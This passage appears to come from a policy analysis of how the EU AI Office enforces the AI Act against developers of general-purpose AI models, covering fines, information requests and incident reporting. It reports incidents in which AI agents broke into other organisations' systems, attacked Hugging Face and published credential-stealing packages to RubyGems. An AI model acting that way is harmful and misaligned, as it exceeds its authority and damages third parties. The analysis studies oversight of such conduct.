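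The dialogues have continued since then. The AI Office describes them as "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and intends to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. The Commission similarly starts with dialogue when dealing with member states, before it sends them a letter of formal notice.

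### The formal powers

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The table lists the steps in order of severity, with the AI Act article for each. Many of the developer's rights come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
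| Structured dialogue | 91 and 93 | Invite the developer to talk before it sends a request or orders a measure | Explain its practices and fix problems early |
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | See the request's legal basis and purpose; ask for more time |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | Get the terms of access in writing; object to an expert who is not independent |
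| Corrective measures | 93 | Order the developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Be heard first, unless the case is urgent; offer binding commitments |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | See the evidence; have at least 21 days to reply; appeal to the Court of Justice |

The Commission doesn't have to take every step before fining a developer. It can fine a developer for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaching the underlying duty. But some steps are linked. For example, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's answers to a request were insufficient, as the law firm article on Mondaq explains.

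A compulsory evaluation could give evaluators much more access than developers have granted voluntarily. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Its access can extend to everything the developer's employees can see. By contrast, METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, and Transluce has less access than an OpenAI employee. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of the evaluators' work, so that the developer cannot study the tests and prepare for the next round.

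The Commission may have trouble finding evaluators. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but OpenAI could object to them, and few other organisations have the skills to do the evaluations.

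Under Article 93, a developer can offer to take specific steps against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding. If the developer breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen the case. This option suits voluntary commitments particularly well because the developer still writes the promise but can no longer loosen the wording on its own, as xAI and Google DeepMind did with their safety frameworks. The Commission would have to insist on precise wording, or it would end up enforcing something as vague as the White House Accord.

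In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This resembles the temporary hold in the escalation rule proposed earlier, except that the procedural rules set no deadline for reviewing the Commission's restriction.

#### How much a fine would deter

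The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover, because 3% of a larger turnover is more than €15 million. A company with $40 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion. In the earlier example, where a developer gained $300 million by skipping safety tests, a fine of that size was enough to deter it if the chance of detection was at least 25%. But a company with $5 billion in turnover would pay at most $150 million, so it would still profit from skipping the tests even if the Commission were certain to catch it.

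Fast growth makes the problem worse, because Article 101 ties fines to the previous year's turnover, while the breach may increase turnover in the current year. The Commission could deter such a company better by keeping its model off the European market, which would also hurt the company immediately rather than at the end of a long case.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and the period restarts each time it sends the developer a request or even invites it to a dialogue, normally up to a total of ten years. Developers therefore gain little by stalling, and the Commission can continue a dialogue without losing its power to fine. But the rules set no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a case could outlast several generations of models.

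### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives it as 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the office had sent them to more than 30 companies. The Commission does not seem to have published the date, but 24 August fits the other evidence. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend, quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

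It was also unclear whether companies had to answer, partly because the AI Office headed the letters "Simple request for information". The Act lets a company ignore a simple request about some AI systems, meaning finished products built on models. Requests about the models themselves come under a different provision, and the European Commission's *Article 91* states that the developer "shall supply the information requested". The August requests were therefore binding, despite their title. According to Mondaq, a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

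According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing Virkkunen's interview with the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models and how they monitor use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations.

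These questions could help the AI Office learn how companies protect their model weights, which is one of the largest gaps in the public record. Companies can tell the Office in confidence what they could not safely publish.

The other set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab48 reports that the recipients of the August requests included Chinese companies. The sources differ on how the two groups of recipients relate. The Star and Borak give "more than 30" as the total number of companies that received any request, so the safety group may overlap with the copyright group or may be small.

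The Commission did not name any recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report. The requests concerned the incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

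By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had not accused any of them of a breach. By 2 December, a hundred days after the first requests, there was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

### Do the rules cover the summer's incidents?

Before the AI Office could penalise OpenAI for failing to report an incident, it would have to show that the Act required a report. Developers must report "serious incidents", but the Act defines these with finished products in mind. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not obviously cause any of these. LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

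The Commission's guidelines interpret the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code does too, and requires signatories to report breaches that their model led to, even indirectly. Neither document binds a court. Meta's complaint that the Code goes further than the Act therefore has some merit, at least on this point. But Meta faces the broader interpretation even if it doesn't sign, because the Commission's guidelines apply to every developer.

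A second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. According to LawAI, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's role. This seems reasonable, but the argument would be much weaker for incidents that involved only internal models, which may be the incidents outsiders most need to hear about.

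OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian health portal. The company may have believed in good faith that the duty did not apply. The AI Office could remove this excuse by amending its guidelines to specify that the duty covers attacks by a model, and whether it covers near misses.

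LawAI also suggests that the AI Office could treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and respond with monitoring instead of sanctions. This would encourage companies to report doubtful cases, but the protection should not extend to serious harm that a company caused by ignoring its own safeguards. Otherwise, companies could avoid sanctions by promptly reporting harm they should have prevented.

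All these incidents also happened before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. The duties were already law, but no one has tested whether the Commission can fine a company for breaches committed during the year of dialogue.

### Whether cooperation paid off

Companies that cooperated early seem to have had an easier time with the copyright requests, which went to companies that had stayed out of the dialogues. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not questioned every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. The AI Office may not have meant this as a reward, since it had less need to question companies that had already told it what it wanted to know. It may also have questioned the others because they had failed to publish a document that the law requires, which would be a good reason to write to them even if they had attended every meeting.

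OpenAI and Anthropic both received formal requests even though they had signed the Code and volunteered documents, and OpenAI had given the Commission early access to a model. This is encouraging, because an overseer that excused its most cooperative companies from hard questions would be giving up on enforcement. Still, the requests were a mild response to models breaking into other organisations' systems, so the companies' cooperation may have helped them. Whether it did depends on how the AI Office would have treated a less cooperative company after the same incidents, which is unknown.

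Meta would be the obvious comparison. Borak mentions hacking incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the AI Office had a reason to question Meta. But Meta, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded by the time Euractiv published its report. The available evidence therefore does not show whether companies that refused to sign faced closer scrutiny than signatories. The Commission could help clarify this without naming companies by publishing how many signatories and non-signatories received requests, how many replied in full, and how many cases went further.

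Any leniency may also be due to a shortage of staff, because an office as small as the AI Office has to settle most matters through dialogue, whatever it thinks of the companies. Pisonero Hernández reported before enforcement began that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

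The European Commission can get some help from outside. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. Those companies may notice problems early, but they may also hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

The first contested case will be much more informative than the requests. If a developer appeals against a fine, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Commission's broad reading of "serious incident" is correct and when the Act covers a model that only the developer's staff use. The size of the fine would also show how much credit a signatory gets for following the Code.

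Such a case would also test whether the Commission is willing to enforce the Act under political pressure. Kelemen and Pavone think it was lenient with member states because it wanted their support for new laws. It does not need OpenAI's support in the same way, but a severe penalty against an American developer could lead the US government to retaliate. Virkkunen has said publicly that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission can now restrict a model if its developer breaches the Act, but it has not yet publicly used this power.
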